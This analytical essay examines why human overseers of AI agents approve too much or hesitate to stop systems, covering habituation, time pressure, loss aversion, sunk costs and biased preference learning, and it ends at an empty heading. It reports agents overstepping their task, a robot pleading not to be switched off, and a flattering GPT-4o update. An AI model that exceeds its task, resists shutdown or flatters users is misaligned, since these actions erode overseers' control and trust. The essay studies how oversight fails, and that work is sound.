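People can do much better when the dangers are common and easy to recognise. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant, one at a time. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the task. The participants refused 59.6% of these and about 5.9% of the actions the task required, which gives a sensitivity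 of 1.8 and a criterion of 0.7.

Yan's participants had only 18 requests to review, all in plain language, and 39% of the requests contained something to catch, so it's impossible to say which of these differences helped. Some of the participants' apparent misses may not have been errors. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, for example, and they may have welcomed the call.

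### The best criterion

A criterion of 1.5 is not a mistake in itself, because the best criterion depends on how rare and how harmful the dangerous commands are. With V as the cost of a needless refusal, the stopping rule says to refuse when the probability of danger is above V / (V + H). Let p be the share of commands that are dangerous, and let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the overseer's level of suspicion is with a dangerous command than with a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the overseer should refuse when

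L > (1 − p)V / (pH).

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how an AI model assesses damaged buildings, includes a formula for L at the overseer's criterion. It is equivalent to L = e^(d′c), so the best criterion is

c* = ln[(1 − p)V / (pH)] / d′.

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that missing it costs 1,000 times as much as a needless refusal. The fraction is then 999/1,000, so its logarithm and the best criterion are both almost 0. If only one command in 100,000 is dangerous, the fraction is about 100 and the best criterion is 5.9, which is so high that the overseer would approve almost every command. The table shows the expected cost per 100,000 commands for an overseer with a sensitivity of 0.78, where a needless refusal costs 1 unit.

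| Share of commands that are dangerous | Best criterion | Cost at the best criterion | Cost at a criterion of 1.5 | Cost of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0 | 69,500 | 89,400 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 | 9,990 | 11,600 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.9 | 1,000 | 3,900 | 1,000 |

An overseer with the same habits throughout is too lenient in the first row and too strict in the other two. A criterion of 1.5, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, would be right if about one command in 3,200 were dangerous. Nobody has published the true share of dangerous commands, so we can't say whether users of Claude Code refuse too rarely or too often.

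With a weak overseer, as in the first row, even the best criterion cuts the cost by only 30% compared with approving everything, and it does so by refusing 35% of harmless commands. Few developers would accept that refusal rate, and the calculation omits the effect of so many decisions on the overseer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a model of this effect in which sending more actions to a tiring reviewer makes the outcome worse. A more sensitive overseer is useful even when dangerous commands are very rare. With a sensitivity of 3.9 and one dangerous command in 100,000, the best criterion is 1.2, and the cost falls from 1,000 to a little over 300.

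A high approval rate alone doesn't prove a bias. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an overseer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9% of commands, more than the 97% that Claude Code users approve. An overseer who approved 97% of commands at random would match those users' approval rate but offer almost no protection.

The prevalence effect is also partly reasonable. *Represented but misread* (2026), a paper on how language models judge whether a text is by an AI, states that when the share of targets changes, an ideal observer should shift the log odds that a case is a target by the same amount for every case. In the blood cell experiment, going from 50% to 10% cancerous cells should have lowered the log odds by ln 9, or about 2.2. Students who wanted to make as few errors as possible would therefore have been right to call fewer cells cancerous, even though they would have missed more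 of the cancerous ones. They would have been biased if they had shifted by more than ln 9, or if a miss mattered more than a false alarm and they had ignored the difference.

The decline during Anthropic's sessions could be reasonable for the same reason. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that one prompt in 50 is dangerous, and gives that guess as much weight as experience with 50 prompts. After 50 harmless prompts, the estimate falls to one in 100. With a sensitivity of 0.78, the best criterion rises by 0.9, and a tester who refused 17% of dangerous commands at the start would then refuse about 3%. The actual rate fell slightly less, to about 5%.

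This doesn't show that the testers reasoned that way, and clicking without reading is still the more natural explanation for missing a clearly dangerous command. But a decline over time does not by itself establish fatigue. It would help to know whether testers recovered after a break, since a break would restore attention without making dangerous commands more common.

### Code review over seven months

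The best long-run data come from public software projects on GitHub, where a person reviews each pull request, a proposed change to the code, before it is added. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in 2025, a total of 11,429 reviews. Across ten equal stages of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

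The rise in approvals probably wasn't due to easier reviews, because the pull requests did not get smaller. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general either, because the approval rate for pull requests by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The rise followed each reviewer's accumulated experience more closely than the calendar date.

Yu and colleagues think habituation, a reflexive loss of attention, fits the data better than well-founded trust. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as carefully as before. However, a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent should also check less, which weakens the argument. Reviewers also comment mostly when they find something to criticise, so better code would produce fewer comments even from someone who read every line.

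The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that time is probably waiting, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. All four of the main agents received updates during the period, so their work may well have improved. If someone who did not know the dates checked a sample of approved pull requests from early and late in the period for faults, the results would do much to settle the question.

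### What developers report

Developers describe both habit and time pressure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another found reading every request exhausting, and a third interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

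Deadlines had a similar effect. One developer said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were in a rush. Time pressure differs from fatigue because it can affect the first request of the day as much as the hundredth, and taking a break would make it worse. It makes time for checking harder to spare, so skipping a check under a deadline is not always a mistake.

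In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the last figure is too low.

Still, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. If that is true, they are overseeing sensibly, by checking more when the harm or the chance of a fault is greater. Most testers in the trial approved a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that the respondents may overestimate how carefully they check. The testers had nothing to lose, though, so the two findings don't strictly conflict.

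In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found less sign of such selectivity in a survey of 203 developers. Asked about seven types of action, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services, so developers did take somewhat more care with sensitive files. But those who worked on safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure people or disrupt operations, reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types.

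Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference small enough to be chance). Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

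Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. It is more likely that careless users run into more incidents, or that people who rely heavily on agents both hear about more incidents and check less, in ways that the adjustment didn't capture.

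Experiencing a failure first-hand may make people more vigilant, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no visible error. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, one success was enough to undo most of the extra vigilance. Participants who missed a defect often said they were highly confident in the result.

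## Loss aversion, sunk costs and the reluctance to stop a system

An overseer who reads every request and spots a possible fault must still be willing to act on it. Stopping a system means giving up something people already have, such as revenue or a service they rely on. If the overseer weighs losing it more heavily than gaining it, they will demand stronger evidence of a fault than the stopping rule requires.

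### Gains and losses from a reference point

The idea comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually whatever they have or expect. An employee who counted on a bonus of 1,000 dollars may experience one of 600 as a loss. In the version that Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, use, an outcome x, measured from the reference point, has the value

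v(x) = x^ρ if x is zero or more, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ if x is negative.

The exponent ρ (rho) is usually below 1, so each extra unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. λ is the weight on losses. With ρ = 1 and λ = 2, a person would turn down a coin toss that wins 15 or loses 10, even though it gains 2.50 on average, because the loss of 10 counts as 20. A person with a λ below 1 is loss tolerant and may accept bets that lose money on average.

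λ affects a choice only if some of the outcomes are gains and others are losses. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all of them equally and cancels out.

### How large λ is

The largest survey of the evidence, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart had earlier arrived at 1.31 from 19 studies, only six of which found significant loss aversion. According to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data and obtained a λ of just 1.07 for bets with equal-sized gains and losses, presented in no particular order.

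Much of the disagreement concerns how researchers measure λ. They often show people a list of coin tosses with a fixed gain and increasing losses, and note where each person starts refusing. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) examines a list in which people could win 100 dollars or lose 10, 25, 50 or 100. Since the loss never exceeds the gain, someone who answered at random would get an average λ of 3.47. Refusing a bet also leaves things as they are, so inertia can look like loss aversion.

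Zeif and Yechiam reran one such list and found that 22.8% of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. When they shuffled the order and included losses larger than the gain, 50.7% accepted, and the average λ fell from 1.46 to 0.92. Across five studies with 2,001 people, λ was 1.16 when losses averaged $40 and 1.54 for amounts such as $100. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* also found a λ of about 1 when gains and losses covered equal ranges, and below 1 when losses covered the wider range.

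The marketing researcher David Gal came to suspect that people who are slow to sell a mug they have just received are mostly showing inertia rather than loss aversion, according to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, reviews the critics' arguments and concludes that loss aversion is a conditional effect that typically appears only when the stakes are material.

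People also differ in how averse they are to losses. Chapman and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in representative US samples and found that about half were loss tolerant. In one sample, 60% accepted a coin toss to win $10 or lose $12, compared with 28% of a group of students. Economists had predicted 30% for the general public and 31% for the students. A fondness for gambling alone does not explain the public's choices, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90.

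Overseers of AI probably resemble the students more than the general public. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, and only 31% of college-educated people under 35 were loss tolerant. This resemblance and the large stakes of a shutdown suggest a λ above 1, perhaps around 1.5, for an overseer who feels the losses personally. This is a guess, because the existing estimates come mostly from bets for modest or imaginary sums, and none comes from people overseeing AI.

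### When a recommendation becomes the reference point

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show how loss aversion could distort decisions people make with an algorithm's advice. In their model, a person receives a recommendation and then chooses between a risky action and a safe one, which correspond to continuing and stopping in the stopping rule. The person judges each outcome against what would have happened if they had followed the recommendation.

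Suppose a needless stop causes a loss of 1, a missed fault causes a loss of 4, and the system recommends continuing. The table shows how the overseer values each outcome when λ = 2.

| | The system is faulty | The system is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, as recommended | Costs 4, which is the reference point | Costs 0, which is the reference point |
| Stop | Costs 0, so it counts as a gain of 4 | Costs 1, so it counts as a loss of 2 |

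Continuing is the reference point, so it produces neither a gain nor a loss. Stopping produces a gain of 4 with probability p and a loss of 2 with probability 1 − p. The overseer therefore stops when 4p > 2(1 − p), or p > 1/3, whereas the benchmark threshold is 0.20. At p = 0.25, for example, the overseer leaves the system running when it should be stopped under the benchmark.

If the system recommends stopping, the reference point moves to the other row. Continuing with a fault then counts as a loss of 8, and continuing without one counts as a gain of 1. The overseer continues only when 8p < 1 − p, so they stop when p is above 1/9 (about 11%).

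In general, the threshold is λV/(λV + H) after a recommendation to continue and V/(V + λH) after a recommendation to stop. The next table gives both thresholds for the different estimates of λ.

| λ | Source of the estimate | Threshold if the advice is to continue | Threshold if the advice is to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No loss aversion | 20% | 20% |
| 1.07 | Re-analysis of balanced bets | 21% | 19% |
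| 1.31 | Smaller meta-analysis | 25% | 16% |
| 1.54 | Balanced bets of about 100 dollars | 28% | 14% |
| 1.955 | Larger meta-analysis | 33% | 11% |

Whether this effect is worth worrying about therefore depends on the disputed value of λ. If λ is 1.07, an overseer would hardly notice the effect, but if it is 1.955, the threshold after one recommendation is nearly three times the threshold after the other.

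A recommendation is also evidence, and an unbiased overseer should take it into account. Suppose an overseer initially puts the probability of a fault at 50%, and knows that the system recommends continuing in 80% of sound cases and 30% of faulty ones. After a recommendation to continue, the probability of a fault falls to about 27%. That is still above the 20% threshold, so the overseer should stop the system. With λ = 2, they let it continue. Unlike an overseer with automation bias, they have done their own checking and reached the right estimate. Their only error is that they demand too much evidence before stopping.

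The shift matters most when a case is hard to judge. An overseer who is certain that the system is faulty stops it whatever the recommendation, because they see no chance of being wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings a recommendation is worse than none, because the overseer follows it instead of using information that only the overseer has.

One of their examples suggests that the average damage from loss aversion can be modest. The person and the machine each see one number, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to at least 1. The machine advises caution when its number is above one half. If the two kinds of error carry losses of 1 and 4, a person without advice has an expected loss of 0.40 per decision. Advice reduces this to 0.20 for a person with no loss aversion and to about 0.22 for a person with λ = 2. The loss-averse person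 therefore does much better using good advice in a biased way than having no advice.

The model is theoretical, and McLaughlin and Spiess do not estimate λ in people who use algorithms. They point to studies that could be consistent with it, including Albright's, in which algorithmic recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions. Other experiments found that people follow advice more closely when they see it before forming their own judgement. These studies are closer to AI oversight than coin-toss experiments are, but people might follow advice for reasons other than loss aversion. Stevenson and Doleac, however, found that judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants.

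### When the running system is the reference point

An overseer may be reluctant to stop a system even without a recommendation to continue. A running system is a natural reference point, like the default setting of a coding agent. Stopping it takes away benefits that people already have, which count as losses, so the calculation is the same as with such a recommendation. With V = 1, H = 4 and λ = 2, the overseer stops the system only if the chance of a fault is above one third.

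Before release, the reference point is the absence of the system, so its benefits count as gains and any harm it does counts as a loss. The overseer would therefore release it only if the chance of a fault were below 11%. At any risk between 11% and 33%, such as 25%, the same overseer would refuse to release the system but also refuse to withdraw it if it were already in use.

Loss aversion and present bias therefore predict different mistakes. A present-biased overseer tends to release a system too early and withdraw it too late, while a loss-averse one tends to do both too late.

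These results assume that the overseer accepts the running system's risks as part of the reference point. If the overseer instead takes it for granted that the system runs and does no harm, both the harm from a fault and the benefits lost by stopping are losses, so λ cancels out and the threshold returns to 20%. That could happen soon after launch, when the overseer still expects everything to go well. Someone who has lived with a system's risks for years might regard them as normal. Predicting a decision from λ therefore also requires knowing what the overseer regards as normal.

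### Four other reasons to keep a system running

An overseer may keep a doubtful system running for reasons other than loss aversion. They may be influenced by money already spent on the system, or they may think that harm they cause by acting is worse than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. They may also fear blame for a needless stop or have grown attached to the system. For each explanation, the table gives a change that should make the overseer more willing to stop with p, H and V unchanged.

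| Explanation | What weighs on the overseer | Change that should make them readier to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Stopping takes away benefits that users have | Users had already been told that the service would end |
| Sunk-cost effect | The company has spent a lot on the system | The company got the same system for free |
| Omission bias | Stopping is an act, continuing is not | Continuing also requires a signed order |
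| Fear of blame | Others would punish a needless stop | Nobody can find out who decided |
| Attachment | The overseer is fond of the system or pities it | An unfamiliar system does the same job equally well |

Making two of these changes separately distinguishes any two of the explanations. If a hospital overseer keeps running an expensive scheduling assistant they have never used, but would switch off an identical free one, the cause is the sunk cost, because they have had no chance to become attached to it. If they insist on keeping a cheap assistant that they have talked to every day for years, attachment is more likely. A secret vote would remove the fear of blame but leave attachment, omission bias and the sunk cost in place.

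Loss aversion and omission bias are the hardest pair to separate, because a running system is usually both the reference point and what continues if nobody acts. A licence that lapses every month unless the overseer renews it would help separate them. A loss-averse overseer would renew it, because letting it lapse still takes a service away from its users. An overseer with omission bias alone would be more willing to let it lapse, because any harm from a fault would follow from their act of renewing it.

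Fear of blame is a private incentive and not necessarily a bias. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that institutions tend to punish one kind of mistake more than the other. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test faces little outcry, and nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have committed no crime. By that logic, we would expect overseers to stop AI systems too readily. But when a commercial system is shut down, customers notice the same day, while nobody sees the harm that the shutdown prevented. Fear of blame could therefore make an overseer either too quick or too slow to stop a system, depending on whom they answer to.

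McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed cost for every departure from a recommendation, mistaken or not, such as the form that some overseers must file after each override. If the system recommends continuing and departing from the advice costs d, the threshold becomes (V + d)/(V + H). With d = 0.5, it is 30%, which looks like loss aversion. The two can be distinguished when the fault is certain, because a loss-averse overseer always stops, while an overseer who faces a d above 4 continues.

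An overseer's attachment to a system is not always a bias either. If they think on reflection that the system's continued existence matters in itself, its loss belongs in V. Attachment distorts the decision if they are swayed by the system's friendly manner, which they would consider irrelevant on reflection.

### Why money already spent matters

Prospect theory offers an explanation of the sunk-cost effect that does not depend on λ. Suppose a company has spent 100 units on an AI product. Finishing it would cost another 20 and give a 15% chance of earning 120, which is worth 18 on average. The company should abandon the product, since the expected earnings of 18 are less than the remaining cost of 20.

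Now suppose that the manager still measures gains and losses from the day before the project began, and that ρ = 0.5, so values are square roots. Stopping means a sure loss of 100, which has a value of −10λ. Continuing gives a 15% chance of breaking even and an 85% chance of losing 120, which has a value of about −9.3λ. The manager continues, because losing another 20 on top of 100 adds little pain and continuing might avoid the loss. All the outcomes are losses or zero, so λ cancels, and the manager would make the same choice without loss aversion.

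A manager who had spent nothing would compare zero with a 15% chance of gaining 100 and an 85% chance of losing 20. The gamble is worth 1.5 − 3.8λ, so they would decline it unless λ was below about 0.4. The difference between the two managers is the sunk-cost effect. It is strongest for someone who hasn't yet accepted that the money is gone, so a new manager who counts gains and losses from today should be less affected.

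A change of manager may not be enough, however. Christopher Olivola's experiments, published in 2018 and involving several thousand people, found that people also honour costs that somebody else has paid. An overseer who inherits a system could therefore be reluctant to abandon their predecessor's investment. The participants made everyday choices, such as whether to use something another person had paid for, and did not oversee AI. The finding makes it plausible that sunk costs affect people who approve systems they did not build, but does not show how much.

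Past spending can also be relevant for good reasons. An expensive system may be costly to replace, or its developers may have tested it more thoroughly. An overseer who gives one of these reasons should be able to show how it changes V or p.

### Switching off a robot that objects

Psychologists have used robots to directly study people's reluctance to switch off a machine. In an experiment that Bartneck and colleagues presented in 2007 (described in IEEE Spectrum's *Good News*), people played a cooperative game with a robot and then had to turn it off. They hesitated three times as long if the robot had been agreeable or had made intelligent suggestions.

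Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, let people choose whether to switch off a robot. They recruited 89 people and analysed the results of 85, nearly all of them students, with an average age of 23. Each participant spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter, who was secretly controlling the robot from another room, then said over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of the participants, the robot objected, begging them not to and saying it was scared.

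| | Left the robot on | Switched it off, or tried to | Average hesitation of those who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot objected | 13 of 43 (30%) | 30 | 10.0 seconds |
| The robot was silent | 1 of 42 (2%) | 41 | 4.7 seconds |

The 28-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is small, and a rough 95% interval runs from about 13 to 42 percentage points. Whether the robot had chatted about itself or stuck to the task made no significant difference to how many people left it on. Among people who heard the objection, those with the task-focused robot hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds on average, perhaps because the objection was out of character.

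Some of those who left the robot on said that they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong or noted that they had a choice. Only the first two reasons resemble attachment, and none is clearly loss aversion. Leaving the robot on did no harm, so H was close to zero and doing so was not a mistake under the stopping rule. The experiment shows that a plea can influence people when nothing is at stake. An overseer facing a 25% chance of a serious fault has a much better reason to ignore a plea.

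Later studies suggest that the reaction depends on the person. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, studied people whom a robot asked to go against a human's instruction. According to the summary in *It was Tragic* (2025), people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to comply with the robot's request not to be turned off, and those with negative attitudes were more likely to turn it off. In the experiment reported in *It was Tragic* itself, participants interpreted a robot's ordinary movement on being turned off in dramatically negative terms, so a robot may make people uncomfortable even without begging to stay on.

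Firm instructions seem to overcome the discomfort. Horstmann and colleagues describe a robot version of Milgram's obedience experiments in which every participant gave the robot the strongest electric shock, although many showed compassion for it. In another study, everyone smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to. A company that wants its staff to be able to shut a system down should therefore probably give them a clear order or rule, because wording such as "if you would like to" lets them hold back out of pity.

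The robot experiments in this section come closest to a shutdown decision, but their participants were not overseers with a duty to reduce risk. The bail studies involve real officials and real consequences, but the judges receive advice from the algorithm and do not decide whether to keep it running. No experiment seems to have tested loss aversion or the sunk-cost effect in people with the authority to stop an AI system.

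### Too much caution after an accident

After an accident, loss aversion can bias an overseer against running a system. Suppose a faulty system did serious harm, the company switched it off, and engineers have repaired it. The overseer now estimates a 15% chance that a serious fault remains. With V = 1 and H = 4, the expected loss is 0.60 from restarting the system and 0.85 from leaving it off, so the overseer should restart it.

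But everyone has got used to the system being off. With λ = 2, the possible harm of 4 counts as 8, so the overseer weighs 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 against 0.85 in forgone benefits and leaves the system off. If the same system had been running throughout with the same 15% risk, they would have left it on. If the overseer makes this decision every month and the harms and benefits are monthly, this caution loses an average of 0.25 units a month.

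Caution after an accident can also be correct. An accident is evidence that the tests missed something, which should raise p for the repaired system and for others like it. An overseer may also overestimate p because the accident is fresh in their mind, which is a different error from loss aversion and has a different remedy. Asking overseers to estimate the risk before they decide would help to tell the two errors apart. An overseer who estimates 40% and refuses to restart is consistent, though the estimate may be wrong. One who estimates 15% and refuses is either using the wrong threshold or has an unstated reason.

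Fear of blame often also makes overseers reluctant to restart a system after an accident, because a second accident would bring much more scrutiny than the first. This fear would also explain why an overseer might refuse to restart a system that they would happily use at home.

Some evidence counts against the idea that accidents make people more sensitive to losses in general. In *Losing my loss aversion*, people who saw bets with a wide range of losses and a narrow range of gains mostly became loss tolerant, while about three-quarters of those who saw the reverse were loss averse. If that carried over to AI, a terrible accident might make the next ordinary fault seem minor. Bets for money are very different from accidents, though, and the calculation above changes only the reference point, not λ.

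### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, although it had presumably spent a great deal on the model. The delay is good evidence against a strong version of the sunk-cost argument, in which a company always releases a model it has paid for.

OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence against the sunk-cost effect itself, because the company did not write the model off and can still hope to recover what it spent. The painful option for the manager in the example above is to accept a certain loss, which a delay avoids. Cancelling the model for good, or abandoning it when repairs would cost more than they were worth, would be a much better test.

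OpenAI's decision to delay the release is not clear evidence against loss aversion either. The model was not yet on sale, so no customer would lose a service. If people at OpenAI took the world without the model as their reference point, any harm from a release would have been a loss and the revenue a gain, so loss aversion predicts a reluctance to release. If they already regarded the planned release and its revenue as theirs, the delay was a loss that they accepted, which is evidence against strong loss aversion. The company's public statements don't show which reference point they used.

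OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a better parallel, because that system was already running. But V was small because the old version was ready to use, so even an overseer with a λ of 2 would have stopped the update quickly. At V = 0.1 and H = 4, the threshold is 2.4% without loss aversion and 4.8% with it, and the chance of a fault was far above both once users had complained.

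Both cases are consistent with a company that weighs risks sensibly, but also with one that stops easily only when it gives up little that it already has. We could tell these apart if the company found the same fault that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in a profitable, widely used model with no ready substitute. If it withdrew that model at about the level of risk that had led it to delay a release, loss aversion would look unimportant. If it demanded much stronger evidence before withdrawing the model, it could still be right, since customers who have built on a model lose more when it disappears than customers who never had it. We would have to subtract that real difference in V before calling the rest a bias.

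## What an AI system can learn from a biased overseer

An AI system that learns what people want by observing what they do will find it hard to tell their aims from their biases, just as it is hard to tell from a company's decisions whether it weighs risks sensibly or clings to what it already has. An overseer who intends to shut down a faulty assistant but keeps putting it off behaves just like one who wants it to keep running. A system that assumes this behaviour shows what the overseer wants will serve the bias instead of the overseer's aims.

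### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the system searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, usually that they choose the best option apart from random slips.

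Suppose an overseer has left a doubtful assistant running for ten weeks, and an AI system initially puts the probability that the overseer wants the assistant off at 50%. Under the usual assumption, an overseer who wanted it off might have a 50% chance of acting in any given week. The chance that such an overseer would do nothing for ten weeks is about 1 in 1,000, so the system raises its probability that the overseer wants the assistant running to 99.9%.

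Now suppose the system assumes that 30% of people who want a shutdown are naive procrastinators who never carry it out. It is then only 77% confident that the overseer wants the assistant running. The system could learn more from the overseer's calendar. If everyone who wants a shutdown puts one in the calendar, and 2% of people who don't want one also do, then finding a planned shutdown there lowers the system's confidence to about 6%.

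### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for such biases. They motivate it with the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could correctly predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

In the examples, people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. They discount hyperbolically, so an outcome d steps away has the weight 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A simple preference for either place doesn't explain her route. If she wanted the café, she should have kept going, and if she wanted donuts, another branch was closer to where she started. Beth has similar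 tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the café.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Let k = 1, and suppose a donut is worth 6 on arrival and the café is worth 13 one step after arrival. The two donut shops are five and six blocks away, and the café is eight blocks away, just past the second shop. At the start, the café counts as 13/10 = 1.3 and the nearer donut shop as 6/6 = 1, so Alice heads for the café. One block from the second shop, the donut counts as 6/2 = 3 and the café as 13/5 = 2.6, so she goes in for a donut. Beth foresees this and takes a detour that adds two blocks, because the café still counts as 13/12 = 1.08, more than the nearer donut shop. If the detour added four blocks, the café would count as 0.93 and she would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

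Given such a walk, the model uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error. From Alice's walk, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive and that, if she is naive, she values the café more than the donut, but not by too much. Beth might have made her detour because she was heading for a noodle shop and did not know it was closed, so the model assigns some probability to that explanation too.

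In another example, the same person goes to the donut shop twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and attributes the detour to chance. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. An overseer's choices can follow a similar pattern if they skip a safety test twice, then the third time ask a colleague beforehand to block the release until the test is done. Counting the choices would suggest that the overseer doesn't care about the test.

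Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the second, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked these three kinds of explanation highest. In the third, 50 people saw the record of two donut choices and one café choice, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café.

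The 54% figure is close to the model's 59%, but this is weak support. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided, and a share of people is not the same as a degree of belief. The experiments also test only whether the model reasons as people do, and both could be wrong about a real procrastinator. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

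### What behaviour cannot reveal

An AI system could not learn what is best for a person just by observing more of their choices. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study an observer who knows how a person discounts future rewards and how often they make mistakes, and who sees how likely they are to choose each option in every situation. Even this observer cannot work out what would be best for the person.

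Joining a gym can illustrate time inconsistency. In this example, joining has a value of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30, with one step between each, and a value t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t). At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. A resolute person keeps to the plan and exercises, a naive one joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees going home and never joins. Someone who gets nothing out of exercise wouldn't join either.

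A variation on the safety test shows why even perfect observation is not enough. Suppose a system knows that an overseer has a present-bias factor of β = 0.5. From how often the overseer starts audits, it has worked out that an audit is worth +1 to them on the day, compared with doing nothing. At least two explanations are consistent with that value.

| Account | Effect on the day | Effect later | Value on the day | Value without present bias |
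|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chore that pays off | −4 | +10 | +1 | +6 |
| A pleasure that backfires | +6 | −10 | +1 | −4 |

The overseer would behave identically under both accounts but should audit only under the first. If β were 1, the last two columns would be the same and the ambiguity would do no harm. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. If a person's weight on the next step, relative to the present, differs from the weight in the benchmark, then for any preferences the person might have, other preferences would produce the same behaviour but a different best decision. The proof covers nearly every situation in which choices affect what happens next, as long as the process ends after a limited number of steps.

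The system has to fill the gap with background knowledge. Few people enjoy audits, so the first account is much more likely. The system could also look at choices made in advance. A month ahead, the overseer would discount both effects equally, so the audit would count as +3 under the first account and −2 under the second, and the overseer would sign up only if the first account were true. But this assumes that signing up is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself, which the system can't establish from behaviour either.

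In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) discuss AI systems whose operators have a legal duty of loyalty to the people they serve, as a doctor or trustee does. They observe that people may want such a service precisely when they can't act in their own best interest, which means their behaviour may be an unreliable guide to that interest. They expect the best results from combining sources such as behaviour, stated preferences and measurements of well-being, each of which has its own faults.

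### When a known bias helps

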